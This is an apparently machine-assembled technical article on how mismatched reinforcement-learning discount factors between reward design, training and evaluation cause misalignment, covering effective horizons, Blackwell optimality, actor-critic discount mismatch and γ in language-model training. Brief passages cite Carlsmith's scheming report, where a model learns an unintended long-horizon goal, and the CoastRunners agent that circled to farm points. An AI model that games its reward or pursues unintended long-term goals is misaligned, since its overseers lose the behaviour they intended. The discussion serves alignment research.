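# Mismatched discount factors in reward design, training and deployment as a source of misalignment

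## Discount factors, effective horizons and the places where they are set

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Training with a low γ favours behaviour that earns rewards soon, while a γ close to 1 favours waiting when that brings a larger total reward. Engineers choose γ or accept a default, often for reasons that have little to do with how far ahead they want the system to look. The people who wrote the reward and the people who use the finished system may each have a different time span in mind. When these spans differ, a system can learn exactly what its training rewarded and still act against what its designers or users wanted, which is a form of misalignment.

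### The decision process and its return

Researchers usually describe the learning problem as a Markov decision process, and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the standard form. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard. The learning system, called the agent, chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and returns a single number called the reward. This cycle is one step. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

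Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, and the return from time t is the sum of later rewards, each shrunk by γ once for every step of further delay:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Suppose an agent can collect either 1 point now or 3 points twenty steps from now, with no other rewards. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9²⁰, about 0.36, so the best policy is to take the single point. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 2.45, so the best policy is to wait. The best policy changes near γ = 0.947. The rewards are the same throughout, so the optimal policy is defined only once both γ and the reward are specified.

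The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so an agent that earns one point per step forever has the same return as an agent that earns one undiscounted point per step for 1/(1−γ) steps and then stops. This is why 1/(1−γ) is used as a rule of thumb for the effective horizon. Rewards at or beyond this horizon still count. When γ is close to 1, a reward 1/(1−γ) steps away still has about 37% of the weight of an immediate reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more precise definition for use in proofs. It defines the ε-effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For ordinary discounting, that number is log_γ(ε), rounded up.

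| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Steps that hold 99% of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 4,603 |

A small change in a discount factor near 1 has a large effect on the effective horizon. Raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, multiplies the horizon by ten.

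At γ = 1 there is no discounting and the formula gives an infinite horizon. The return then stays finite only if the task ends. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates tasks with a fixed number of steps, tasks that stop at a terminal state, and endless tasks, which need either a γ below 1 or a different objective, the average reward per step. Language models are trained on tasks that end, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training them use γ = 1.

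### Three readings of γ

People who write down the same formula can mean quite different things by it.

Economists, following Paul Samuelson's 1937 model, interpret γ as a time preference, meaning that a person values a reward next year less than the same reward today. The equivalent interest rate is (1−γ)/γ, so a yearly γ of 0.95 corresponds to about 5.3%.

γ can also stand for a chance of survival. Imagine that after each step the whole process stops with probability 1−γ, for reasons outside the agent's control: an engine fails, or someone switches the robot off. A reward t steps away arrives only if the process lasts that long, which has probability γ^t. The expected total of plain, undiscounted rewards then equals the discounted return, and the effective horizon is the expected lifetime. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, offer the same philosophical justification,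 with an agent that dies with probability 1−γ at each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) generalises the idea by matching other discount functions to other distributions of hazard. The weak spot is the constant risk. As Dewanto and Gallagher point out, one fixed γ may describe termination badly when it depends on the state or on what the agent does, and a robot near a cliff edge is in exactly that position.

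In most of the engineering literature, γ is instead a device that makes learning easier. Dewanto and Gallagher call it "artificial" because it belongs to the solution method and not to the task. It keeps infinite sums of rewards finite. It also makes the standard calculation of values converge, because each round of updating shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Finally, it reduces noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, which depend on many chance events, but this adds a systematic error to the estimates.

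When data are scarce, planning over a shorter horizon than the true one can also produce a better policy. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* for agents that plan with a model estimated from data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) explained part of the reason precisely in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. For several common learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularization term, a penalty that discourages the learner from fitting noise in its data. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that a shorter horizon may help especially when the agent sees only part of the state.

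So a low γ can be good engineering even for people who care about the distant future. If γ represents a real preference or hazard, changing it changes the problem and which policy is right. If γ is a device, the engineers are knowingly optimising something other than what they want, hoping the resulting policy will also do well on what they want. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, say that the real objective in most applications is the undiscounted total, which, if right, would make γ a device in most cases.

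### Steps and clock time

The formula 1/(1−γ) gives the effective horizon in steps. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish algorithmic time (the number of actions taken) from physical time. If each step lasts δt seconds, the horizon in seconds is roughly δt/(1−γ).

A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 100 steps, or ten seconds. If a faster controller makes it act fifty times a second and nobody changes the reward or γ, the horizon drops to two seconds, so the objective becomes five times more short-sighted. To keep the ten-second horizon, the engineers would have to raise γ to 0.99^(1/5), about 0.998. Tallec and colleagues build this correction in by using γ^δt as the discount per step. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode*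 (2026) instead starts from a physical horizon of 100 time units and a step of 10, and derives γ = 0.9 from them.

For language models, even the size of a step is a modelling choice. A step can be one token (a word or a piece of one) or one complete response (*SeeUPO*, 2026). *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses both views of the same interaction, with γ = 0.95 from turn to turn and γ = 1 from token to token. Applied to turns, 0.95 gives a horizon of twenty exchanges with the environment. Applied to tokens, it would give a horizon of twenty tokens, perhaps a sentence. Similarly, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, which is about a paragraph if a step is a token and a little more than three months if it is a day. The discount factors of two systems can therefore be compared only if we know what a step is in each.

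### Where a horizon enters a system

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, shows how many horizons one system can have. Each step covered 0.133 seconds of play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a horizon of 180 seconds for one trained agent, at γ = 0.9993, and describes further training with horizons of six to twelve minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives γ = 1 − 1/6300, a horizon of about fourteen minutes. The learning algorithm passed its corrections back through only sixteen steps of the network's memory, or 2.1 seconds. People cared about who won the game, which lasted forty minutes on average.

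The discount factor in the training objective, γ_train, is the most visible of these settings, but the reward itself often has a horizon built in. Designers who want faster learning add a shaping reward for intermediate progress, and the standard formula for it contains its own discount factor, γ_shape. A reward can have a horizon even when no γ appears in it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Rewarding an agent for a means relies on a forecast of what that means will bring about, and every forecast covers some stretch of time. A reward inferred from a person's behavior also depends on a horizon, because researchers have to assume how far ahead the person was looking.

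Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* describes an extreme case in which a company immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise the company's long-run profits. Training could credit each action with only its immediate reward (γ_train = 0), and that reward would still depend on the action's expected effect on profits over the coming years.

Episode length also limits the horizon, because reward after an episode ends never enters the return. This limit can differ from the horizon implied by γ_train. Tang and colleagues note that on many simulated robot-control tasks, the usual γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, while researchers evaluate the result over 1,000. Training can also encourage a model to care about consequences beyond what engineers call an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive" episode, a natural-looking unit such as one chat with a user, from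 the "incentivized" episode, the span beyond which training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about consequences. For a language model in training, someone might call the prediction of one token an episode, but as he understands it, the usual architecture also rewards the model for computation that helps with later tokens.

Some systems keep planning after training, and whoever runs them also sets a horizon, as a search depth or as a γ inside the planner. A game program that always looks eight moves ahead has a rolling horizon, which advances with every move. A planner with a fixed lifetime counts reward only up to a set date.

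The last horizon is the span over which people judge the result. It might be the length of a benchmark run, or the years a company has to maintain code the system wrote. When expressed as a discount factor, this horizon has the symbol γ_judge. People seldom write it down, which makes it the easiest horizon to get wrong.

### What counts as a mismatch

Any horizon of this kind is a list of weights, one for each future date. Only the proportions between the weights matter because, as Lattimore and Hutter note, multiplying all of them by the same positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Two horizons are therefore mismatched if, when both are expressed in the same unit of time, their weights are not proportional over the dates the task can reach. For example, γ = 0.99 at ten actions a second matches γ = 0.998 at fifty almost perfectly, but using γ = 0.99 at both speeds creates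 a mismatch. A smooth discount and a hard cut-off match exactly only in trivial tasks.

A mismatch in this sense may do no harm. The loss, measured by the standard that people care about, is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy that is optimal for the other horizon. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between 1 point now and 3 points in twenty steps. If γ_judge is 0.99, an agent that behaves optimally for γ_train = 0.95 waits for the 3 points and loses nothing, although 0.95 is far from 0.99. With γ_train = 0.9, it takes the single point and loses about 1.45. If people instead judge by 0.9 and the agent acts on 0.99, it waits when they would have wanted the point now, and the loss is about 0.64. The size of the gap between two discount factors is a poor guide to the harm, which depends on whether the best choice at some point in the task differs between them.

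### The objective's γ and the policy's goals

All of this concerns optimal policies, and a trained system is not necessarily optimal. γ is part of the training objective, but the trained policy need not contain that number or any goal with the corresponding horizon.

Policy-gradient methods, the dominant family for training language models, let the policy act, compute the return that followed each action, and make the action more or less likely accordingly. The discount factor γ determines how much each later reward counts toward an action's credit. With γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps after an action adds about half a percent of its size to that action's credit; with γ = 0.99, it adds about 60%. After training, engineers keep the network but not the objective, so γ affects the deployed model only through its influence on which behaviors were reinforced.

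Alex Turner made the corresponding argument about reward itself in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. If people reward a robot for putting trash in a can, he argues, the updates strengthen whatever computations led to the trash going in, and those will mostly concern trash, not the reward signal. One objection is that training selects for policies with a high return. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with a high return in training, and that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing people who pursue fitness as such. This reply shows that the inference from objective to goal can fail, but not how often. A policy that scored close to the maximum must at least have acted, in the situations it met, much as an agent with the training horizon would. Turner also limits his claim to policy-gradient methods that learn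 no model of the environment. He accepts that value iteration, which recomputes a full table of values until they settle, converges on the policy that maximises return. The behaviour of a policy found this way would therefore reflect the training horizon.

Training on a short horizon removes direct pressure towards long-term goals but does not rule them out. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn that goal, or it might learn to maximise gold coins over all time, which could earn as much reward in every ten-minute test.

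The phrase "deployment discount" can mean the explicit γ that a system plans with while in use or, for a network without one, a rate fitted to its behaviour. To fit that rate, researchers offer the model choices between sooner and later rewards and find the value that best reproduces its answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave several models a 27-item questionnaire designed for people. The fitted rate k, under which money delayed by 1/k days loses half its value, was 0.0016 for the Claude and Gemini models and 0.013 for human controls, which correspond to half-value delays of roughly 625 and 77 days. Asking a small Qwen model to answer as a heroin user raised its rate from 0.0025 to 0.0041. A prompt cannot change the training γ, so the fitted rate must measure something else, and answers about hypothetical money are weak evidence of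 how a model would divide its effort over a long task. A model may not even have a stable rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not follow the pattern that discounting predicts, in which a larger premium makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less so.

"Deployment discount" can also mean γ_judge, the weight that people put on later results of the system's work. This weight describes the people, and nothing inside the network has to correspond to it.

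## Training with one discount factor and judging by another

If the later reward in the earlier choice between 1 point now and 3 points in 20 steps is raised to 5 points, the two options tie at γ = 5^(−1/20), about 0.923. An agent trained at γ_train = 0.9 still takes the single point. People who judge by γ_judge = 0.99 value the later reward at 4.09 points, so by their standard the agent's choice is worth 3.09 points less than the alternative.

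The flip point rises with the delay. It is 0.992 if the 5 points arrive after 200 steps and 0.9992 if they arrive after 2,000. An engineer who chooses γ = 0.99 using short test tasks will see the agent wait, as it should. On a version of the task ten times longer, with the same rewards, the same γ produces an agent that takes the single point.

### How large the loss can get

If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum Rmax, the loss is at most

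(γ_judge − γ_train) · Rmax / ((1 − γ_judge)(1 − γ_train)).

Jiang and colleagues proved this as part of a larger result on planning with estimated models. Petrik and Scherrer had already derived the same expression in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*. It rearranges to Rmax times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ_judge) − 1/(1 − γ_train).

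| γ_train | γ_judge | Effective horizons | Largest possible loss under the bound | Share of the most any policy can earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 10 and 100 | 90 Rmax | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 20 and 100 | 80 Rmax | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 100 and 200 | 100 Rmax | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 100 and 1,000 | 900 Rmax | 90% |

The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so raising the discount factor can only raise a policy's value, and by at most Rmax times the difference in horizons. When γ_train is lower than γ_judge, the policy that is optimal at γ_judge loses at most that amount when it is rescored at γ_train. The trained policy scores at least as well at γ_train, because it is optimal there, and rescoring it at γ_judge can only raise its value. Its value at γ_judge is therefore at most that amount below the optimum. The same argument works when γ_train is higher than γ_judge,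 with the two horizons swapped.

In the opening example Rmax is 5, so the bound is 450 points, while the actual loss was 3.09. The bound is so much larger because it also covers tasks that give a reward at every step, whereas the example gives only one. Petrik and Scherrer remark that their bound is tight, but their theorem concerns the difference between the best values attainable at two discount factors. That difference can equal the bound even in a problem with a single policy, where it is impossible to choose the wrong one.

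Actual losses can still come close to the maximum. Suppose an agent can choose either Rmax per step for seven steps and then nothing forever, or nothing for seven steps and then Rmax per step forever. At γ_train = 0.9, the early reward is worth slightly more, 5.2 Rmax to 4.8 Rmax, so the agent learns to choose it. At γ_judge = 0.99, the two options are worth 6.8 Rmax and 93.2 Rmax, so the agent loses about 86 Rmax out of a possible 90 Rmax. The short training horizon causes such a large loss here because the agent can't reverse its early choice.

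### One policy for every γ near 1

In the opening example, a mismatch does no harm as long as both discount factors are above 0.923. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a similar threshold, with some policy that is optimal for every γ between it and 1. Researchers call such a policy Blackwell-optimal. It also earns the highest average reward per step.

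*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) explains why the best policy stops changing once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. So is the difference between the values of two policies, and unless that difference is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. A finite problem has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there is some γ below 1 past which no two of them change order and the best one stays best.

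Below the threshold, the best policy can switch back and forth as γ increases. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent chooses among three actions, worth 1, 6γ − 8γ², and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is best up to γ = 1/4, the second is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and then the first is best again. Training at γ = 0.2 therefore picks the right action for a judge at 0.99, while training at 0.4, which is closer to 0.99, picks the wrong one and loses about 2.9 points. They also show that two policies can alternate as the optimal one any number of times, with switches at any chosen values of γ. Moving γ_train towards γ_judge is therefore not guaranteed to improve the result until both are past the last switch.

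The last option in the example causes a subtler problem because it ties with the value 1 at exactly γ = 3/4. An agent trained at that discount factor could settle on it and be slightly wrong for every higher γ. A Blackwell-optimal policy may thus be optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards while a worse policy ties with it at some higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which such ties no longer occur, here 3/4, and note that earlier authors had often treated the two thresholds as the same.

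### Why the threshold is hard to know or reach

Grand-Clément and Petrik give an explicit upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor that depends only on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. The bound is very conservative. For a problem with three states, deterministic moves and whole-number rewards of at most 5, it gives an effective horizon of about 7 × 10¹⁹ steps. Linear programming can still solve the problem at that γ in a reasonable time if every number in it is known exactly, but the bound is useless for a learning agent.

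Better mathematics narrows the limit but cannot remove the difficulty, because some small problems need enormous horizons. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of them. An agent can rest and earn nothing, or give up points for an attempt that must succeed several times in a row to reach a state that earns 1 point per step forever. A failure sends it back to the start. With five states, a loss of 3 points for trying and a one-in-ten chance at each stage, four successes in a row have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and trying becomes worthwhile only at an effective horizon of about 30,000 steps. Each extra state multiplies that horizon by ten.

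Even when the threshold is known, reaching it can take too much computation. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the work of solving a discounted problem grows with 1/(1−γ), and with its cube for some methods that learn without a given model. With cubic growth, a horizon ten times longer takes a thousand times as much work.

Allamigeon and colleagues also note that no general limit exists unless the rewards are integers and the probabilities are fractions with a known denominator. The opening example shows why. If the later reward shrinks from 5 points to 1.001, the flip point rises to 0.99995, an effective horizon of 20,000 steps. If it shrinks to exactly 1, taking the point now is best for every γ below 1 and there is no flip, so a measurement error of a thousandth of a point can determine whether a flip point exists. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) observes more generally that the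 threshold jumps as the problem's parameters change, which complicates its use with noisy data.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies a corridor with a small reward at one end. The agent can stay there and receive ε per step, or walk H steps to a state that gives 1 per step forever. Staying is optimal whenever ε > γ^H. With ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, walking becomes optimal only when γ exceeds about 0.9954, so an agent trained at the common setting of 0.99 stays forever, receiving 0.01 per step when it could eventually have received 1. Denis proves that someone who knows only two of the three quantities (the distance, the small reward and the large one) cannot choose a safe γ, because for any choice there is a corridor consistent with what they know in which the agent still stays at the small reward.

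Denis also tested discount factors just above the threshold. The learner was delayed Q-learning, which has been proven to end, with high probability, within a chosen tolerance of the optimal value. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs took about 26 billion samples and ended at the small reward. With γ = 0.85, about 0.003 above the threshold, and a tolerance of 0.1, all five runs found the large one. Because Denis changed the tolerance as well as γ, the difference in results can't be attributed to γ alone. Near the threshold, the two policies have almost the same value (the measured gap was under 0.0005), so an algorithm can satisfy its accuracy guarantee with either, even though one is far worse by the long-run standard.

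Denis applies this to a well-known agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent drove its boat in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Most people cite this as an example of a badly written reward, but Denis suggests that the cause could be a low γ combined with a distracting reward nearby. The right explanation depends on how many points each behaviour earns. If finishing earns more points in total than circling, a higher γ would fix the behaviour. If the boat can keep collecting points for as long as it circles, a higher γ makes circling even more attractive, and only a different reward will help.

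### Cycles and total reward

People often judge by the plain total of rewards, and it is tempting to treat that as the limiting case where γ_train only has to be close enough to 1. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which no γ is close enough. An agent in state 1 can pay 1 point to move to state 2. From there it can pay another point to leave the task for good, or go back to state 1 and receive a reward of γ. (It can also stay in state 1 at a cost of 1 per step, which is never worthwhile.)

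Leaving loses 2 points in total. Going round forever loses 1 − γ on each lap, so its total falls without limit. But starting from state 1, the endless loop has a discounted return of −1 + γ² − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁴ + …, which equals −1 because everything after the first term cancels. Leaving has a discounted return of −1 − γ, which is worse. So for every γ below 1, the policy with the best discounted return has the worst possible total.

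This does not contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the reward for going back is set equal to γ, so each γ defines a different problem. If the reward is fixed at 0.99, the theorem applies, and leaving becomes optimal once γ passes about 0.9967. The example shows that no value of γ is safe for every task with cycles. The smaller the loss per lap, the closer γ has to be to 1 before leaving the cycle maximizes the discounted return.

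Yin and colleagues also bound the loss in total reward for an agent trained on discounted reward. Part of their bound shrinks as the agent's value estimates improve, but another part is proportional to (1 − γ) times the length of the longest possible episode, however good the estimates are. If an agent can circle forever, that part is infinite and the bound is uninformative. They propose keeping γ the same and changing the value assigned to the end of the task. In the example, a bonus of slightly more than 1/γ for leaving makes leaving optimal. However, the designer has to know that leaving is desirable, and in other tasks, such as balancing a pole for as long as possible, the best policy is itself a cycle.

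### Lowering γ on purpose

Practitioners often do better with a low γ, although the arguments so far seem to favor the highest one available. Petrik and Scherrer found an example in Tetris, where a line cleared late counts as much as one cleared early, so the natural γ is 1. They trained players with approximate value iteration, which repeatedly updates a simplified estimate of how good each board is, and scored them by total lines cleared. The players averaged about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and just over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, an effective horizon of six to eight moves.

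The lower γ increases the error from using the wrong horizon but reduces the error from bad estimates, which accumulates over the horizon. Petrik and Scherrer caution that the standard bounds on estimation error are too loose to explain the Tetris result by themselves. They add that a Tetris player clears a line, and so earns reward, only once every 2.5 moves on average, while the approximation introduces error at every move. Shortening the horizon therefore removes more error than reward.

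Jiang and colleagues describe the same trade-off as overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit the noise in its data. They hold the rewards fixed and count how many policies could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), the policy that takes the highest immediate reward everywhere. The count never falls as γ rises, and near 1 it includes almost every policy. A low γ thus leaves fewer policies for noisy data to choose between. Their full bound adds to the horizon term a second one for estimation error,

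(2Rmax / (1 − γ_train)²) · √( log(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / δ) / 2n ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the count of possible optimal policies, n is the number of samples for each action in each state, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

The bound is not much use as a guarantee. For ten states, two actions, 20 samples each, δ = 0.05 and γ_train = 0.9, counting all 1,024 policies, the estimation term alone is about 117 Rmax, although no policy can lose more than 100 Rmax at γ_judge = 0.99. Denis raises this objection to such bounds in general. Lefebvre and Durand have since derived a bound that uses the Blackwell discount factor and is tighter when the estimated model is poor enough, but computing it requires the true model.

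The direction of the effect is better supported, because Jiang and colleagues tested it. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, fixed γ_judge at 0.99, and had a planner estimate each problem from 5 to 50 short recorded runs. Averaged over the problems, the best γ_train rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65. They saw the same pattern in a search program with an accurate simulator. An intermediate search depth always scored best, and the best depth grew as the program sampled more simulated futures. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a similar bound for random problems is lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples, and at the full γ with more than 900,000.

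The best γ_train depends on how much data the agent has. A value that suited a small data set becomes a handicap as data accumulates, because the estimation error shrinks while the horizon error remains. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ_train by cross-validation, which means planning on part of the data with each candidate value, scoring the plans on the rest, and keeping the value that scores best. In their tests this came close to the best fixed choice at every data size. The scoring uses γ_judge, so someone must choose that value first. Training with a lower γ also relies on good short-horizon behaviour being good over the long horizon. This is largely true in Tetris, where clearing lines soon keeps the stack low. It is false in Denis's corridor, so a low γ fails there however accurate the estimates are.

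### Two discount factors in one algorithm

Much of the software for training agents mixes two discount factors in a single update. Actor-critic algorithms train a policy, the actor, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. If the objective is discounted reward from the start of an episode, γ should appear in two places. The critic should use it to shrink rewards that come long after an action. The actor's update for an action at step t should also be multiplied by γ^t, because the action's consequences begin t steps after the start. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 should count about 0.7% as much as the first.

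Common code keeps the discount in the critic but leaves the factor γ^t out of the policy update, so late decisions count in full. Tang and colleagues explain that the factor is usually left out because, with it, the agent hardly learns from the later part of a 1,000-step episode on which people will judge it. They report that keeping the factor and raising γ to 0.999 rarely works well, perhaps because the estimates become noisier or because good and bad actions become hard to tell apart.

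*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) describes what this mixed update optimises as an open problem. It cites a proof by Nota and Thomas that the update does not follow the gradient of any fixed objective, along with a counterexample in which the update leads to a policy that is poor by both discounted and total reward. It also cites work showing that the update can still reach the optimal policy when the agent stores a separate, exact value for every state. With a neural network, then, the policy may not be maximising any objective that uses the γ in the configuration file.

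To find out why the mixture works so well, Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. They capped episodes at 1,000 steps, tuned the learning rate separately for each variant, and averaged 30 runs for every curve. They tried critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, and judged the results by total reward. The best discount was always below 1, although theory calls for 1.

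Less noise in the estimates is part of the reason. To look for other reasons, the experimenters gave the critic extra sampled transitions at each step, which should have reduced the noise further. With a critic discount of 1, this made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks, a sign that the critic was generalising badly to states it had not trained on. They then replaced the discounted critic with one that predicts the undiscounted reward over the next H steps. When the network learned predictions only up to the H in use, it usually did best with H shorter than the full episode. When it always learned all 1,024 horizons and the experimenters changed only which prediction they used, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. This suggests that long-horizon values require internal features that are harder to learn, a difficulty that a lower γ avoids.

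Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary PPO beat DisPPO, a version that restores the missing γ^t, in 8 of 12 tasks even when they scored both by discounted reward. Each task paired a robot with a value of γ. They suspected that late steps were helping the network learn useful features, so they built a third version, AuxPPO, in which the extra weight on late steps trains the network's shared layers but not the policy's output. AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all eight of those tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five.

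They then reversed the sign of the reward in each episode once γ^t dropped below 0.05, which happens after 59 steps at γ = 0.95. Discounted evaluation gives very little weight to later steps, but ordinary PPO gives them full weight in training. Ordinary PPO now lost to both DisPPO and AuxPPO by a large margin in 10 of the 12 tasks. Leaving out γ^t treats every step as equally important, which helps discounted performance only when the late part of an episode rewards much the same behaviour as the early part.

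## How the discount factor changes what language-model agents learn

The best discount factor in Zhang and colleagues' simulated-robot experiments was always below 1. But engineers who train language models with reinforcement learning nearly always use exactly 1, for reasons that do not apply to robots.

### Why γ is usually 1

Yang and colleagues explain the standard set-up, in which the model writes a response and a checker or a learned reward model scores it once, at the end. Every earlier step has a reward of zero. The response always ends, at a stop token or a length limit, so γ does not have to be below 1. At γ = 1, the return is the final score, however long the response is. At any lower γ, the return at the start of the response shrinks with each additional token, and responses can run to thousands of tokens. With γ = 0.99, the return at the first token of a 1,000-token response would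 be about 0.004% of the final score.

The training algorithm often determines γ too. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the update makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the group's average. The same comparison applies to every token in an attempt. GRPO learns no value estimates, so it avoids the difficulty with long-range values that favoured a low γ for robots. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents, that when engineers apply GRPO to a task with many turns, they treat the whole interaction as a single action, which fixes γ at 1 whether or not they intended it.

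Some engineers set the discount factor γ to 1 even when the algorithm has a critic. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) uses PPO with γ = 1 and also sets λ, a second decay parameter in PPO's credit formula, to 1. The critic's estimates for later states then cancel out, and each token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. *EPO* (2025) trains agents on household and science text games with one pass-or-fail reward and γ = 1, so every turn in an episode has the same return.

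Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a text adventure with two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest, discounting per token. With all other settings equal, the model won 78% of 100 test games when trained with γ = 1 and 66% when trained with γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 tokens. They list one result per setting, so part of the gap could be chance.

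### The penalty on length

An agent that calls tools works in turns: it acts, reads the result and acts again. Engineers can then discount once per turn. If an episode lasts T turns and ends with a reward R, the turn at position t gets credit γ^(T−t)·R. The last turn always gets R in full. With γ = 0.95, the first turn gets 0.63R if the agent succeeds in 10 turns but only 0.23R if it takes 30. (At γ = 0, every turn except the last would get nothing.)

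*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this and calls it a "length tax". Adding a turn lowers the credit of every earlier turn by 1 − γ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come, or 5% of that value at γ = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether the agent used the turn to make a pointless query or to check its work.

When γ is below 1, extra turns increase an agent's expected reward only if they raise its chance of success enough to offset the discount. Suppose an agent can finish in 20 turns with a 60% chance of success, or work for 30 turns and succeed more often. At γ = 0.95, ten more turns multiply the reward by 0.95¹⁰, about 0.599, so even certain success in 30 turns is worth slightly less than a 60% chance in 20. People who care only whether the job gets done would prefer the longer attempt if its success rate were above 60%.

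This pressure towards brevity depends on the sign of the reward. If failure earned −1 instead of 0, discounting would shrink the penalty for a late failure, and an agent that expected to fail would gain by prolonging the task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a web research agent that takes 23 reasoning steps on average and whose training discounts rewards only for correct attempts. The stated aim is shorter and more efficient exploration, but the description gives neither the value of γ nor a comparison with undiscounted training.

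### Shorter work at no cost

In one *GEM* experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, it receives feedback on whether the number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never needs more than six guesses. Without discounting, a model that counts up from 1 gets the same reward as one that uses binary search, provided it finds the number within the turn limit. Lower values of γ reward finding the number early, and they brought the average number of turns down towards log₂(50), about 5.6, which Liu and colleagues give as the optimum. They note that researchers using GRPO have had to tune the maximum number of turns to get similar efficiency.

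Mathematical reasoning is a harder test, because it is unclear in advance how much of the reasoning a model needs. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO but multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. For γ close to 1, the expected value of this reward is approximately

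p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the successful attempts. As γ approaches 1 the length term fades, so accuracy comes first and length only decides between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts. As with other Blackwell thresholds, the γ at which this begins is hard to know.

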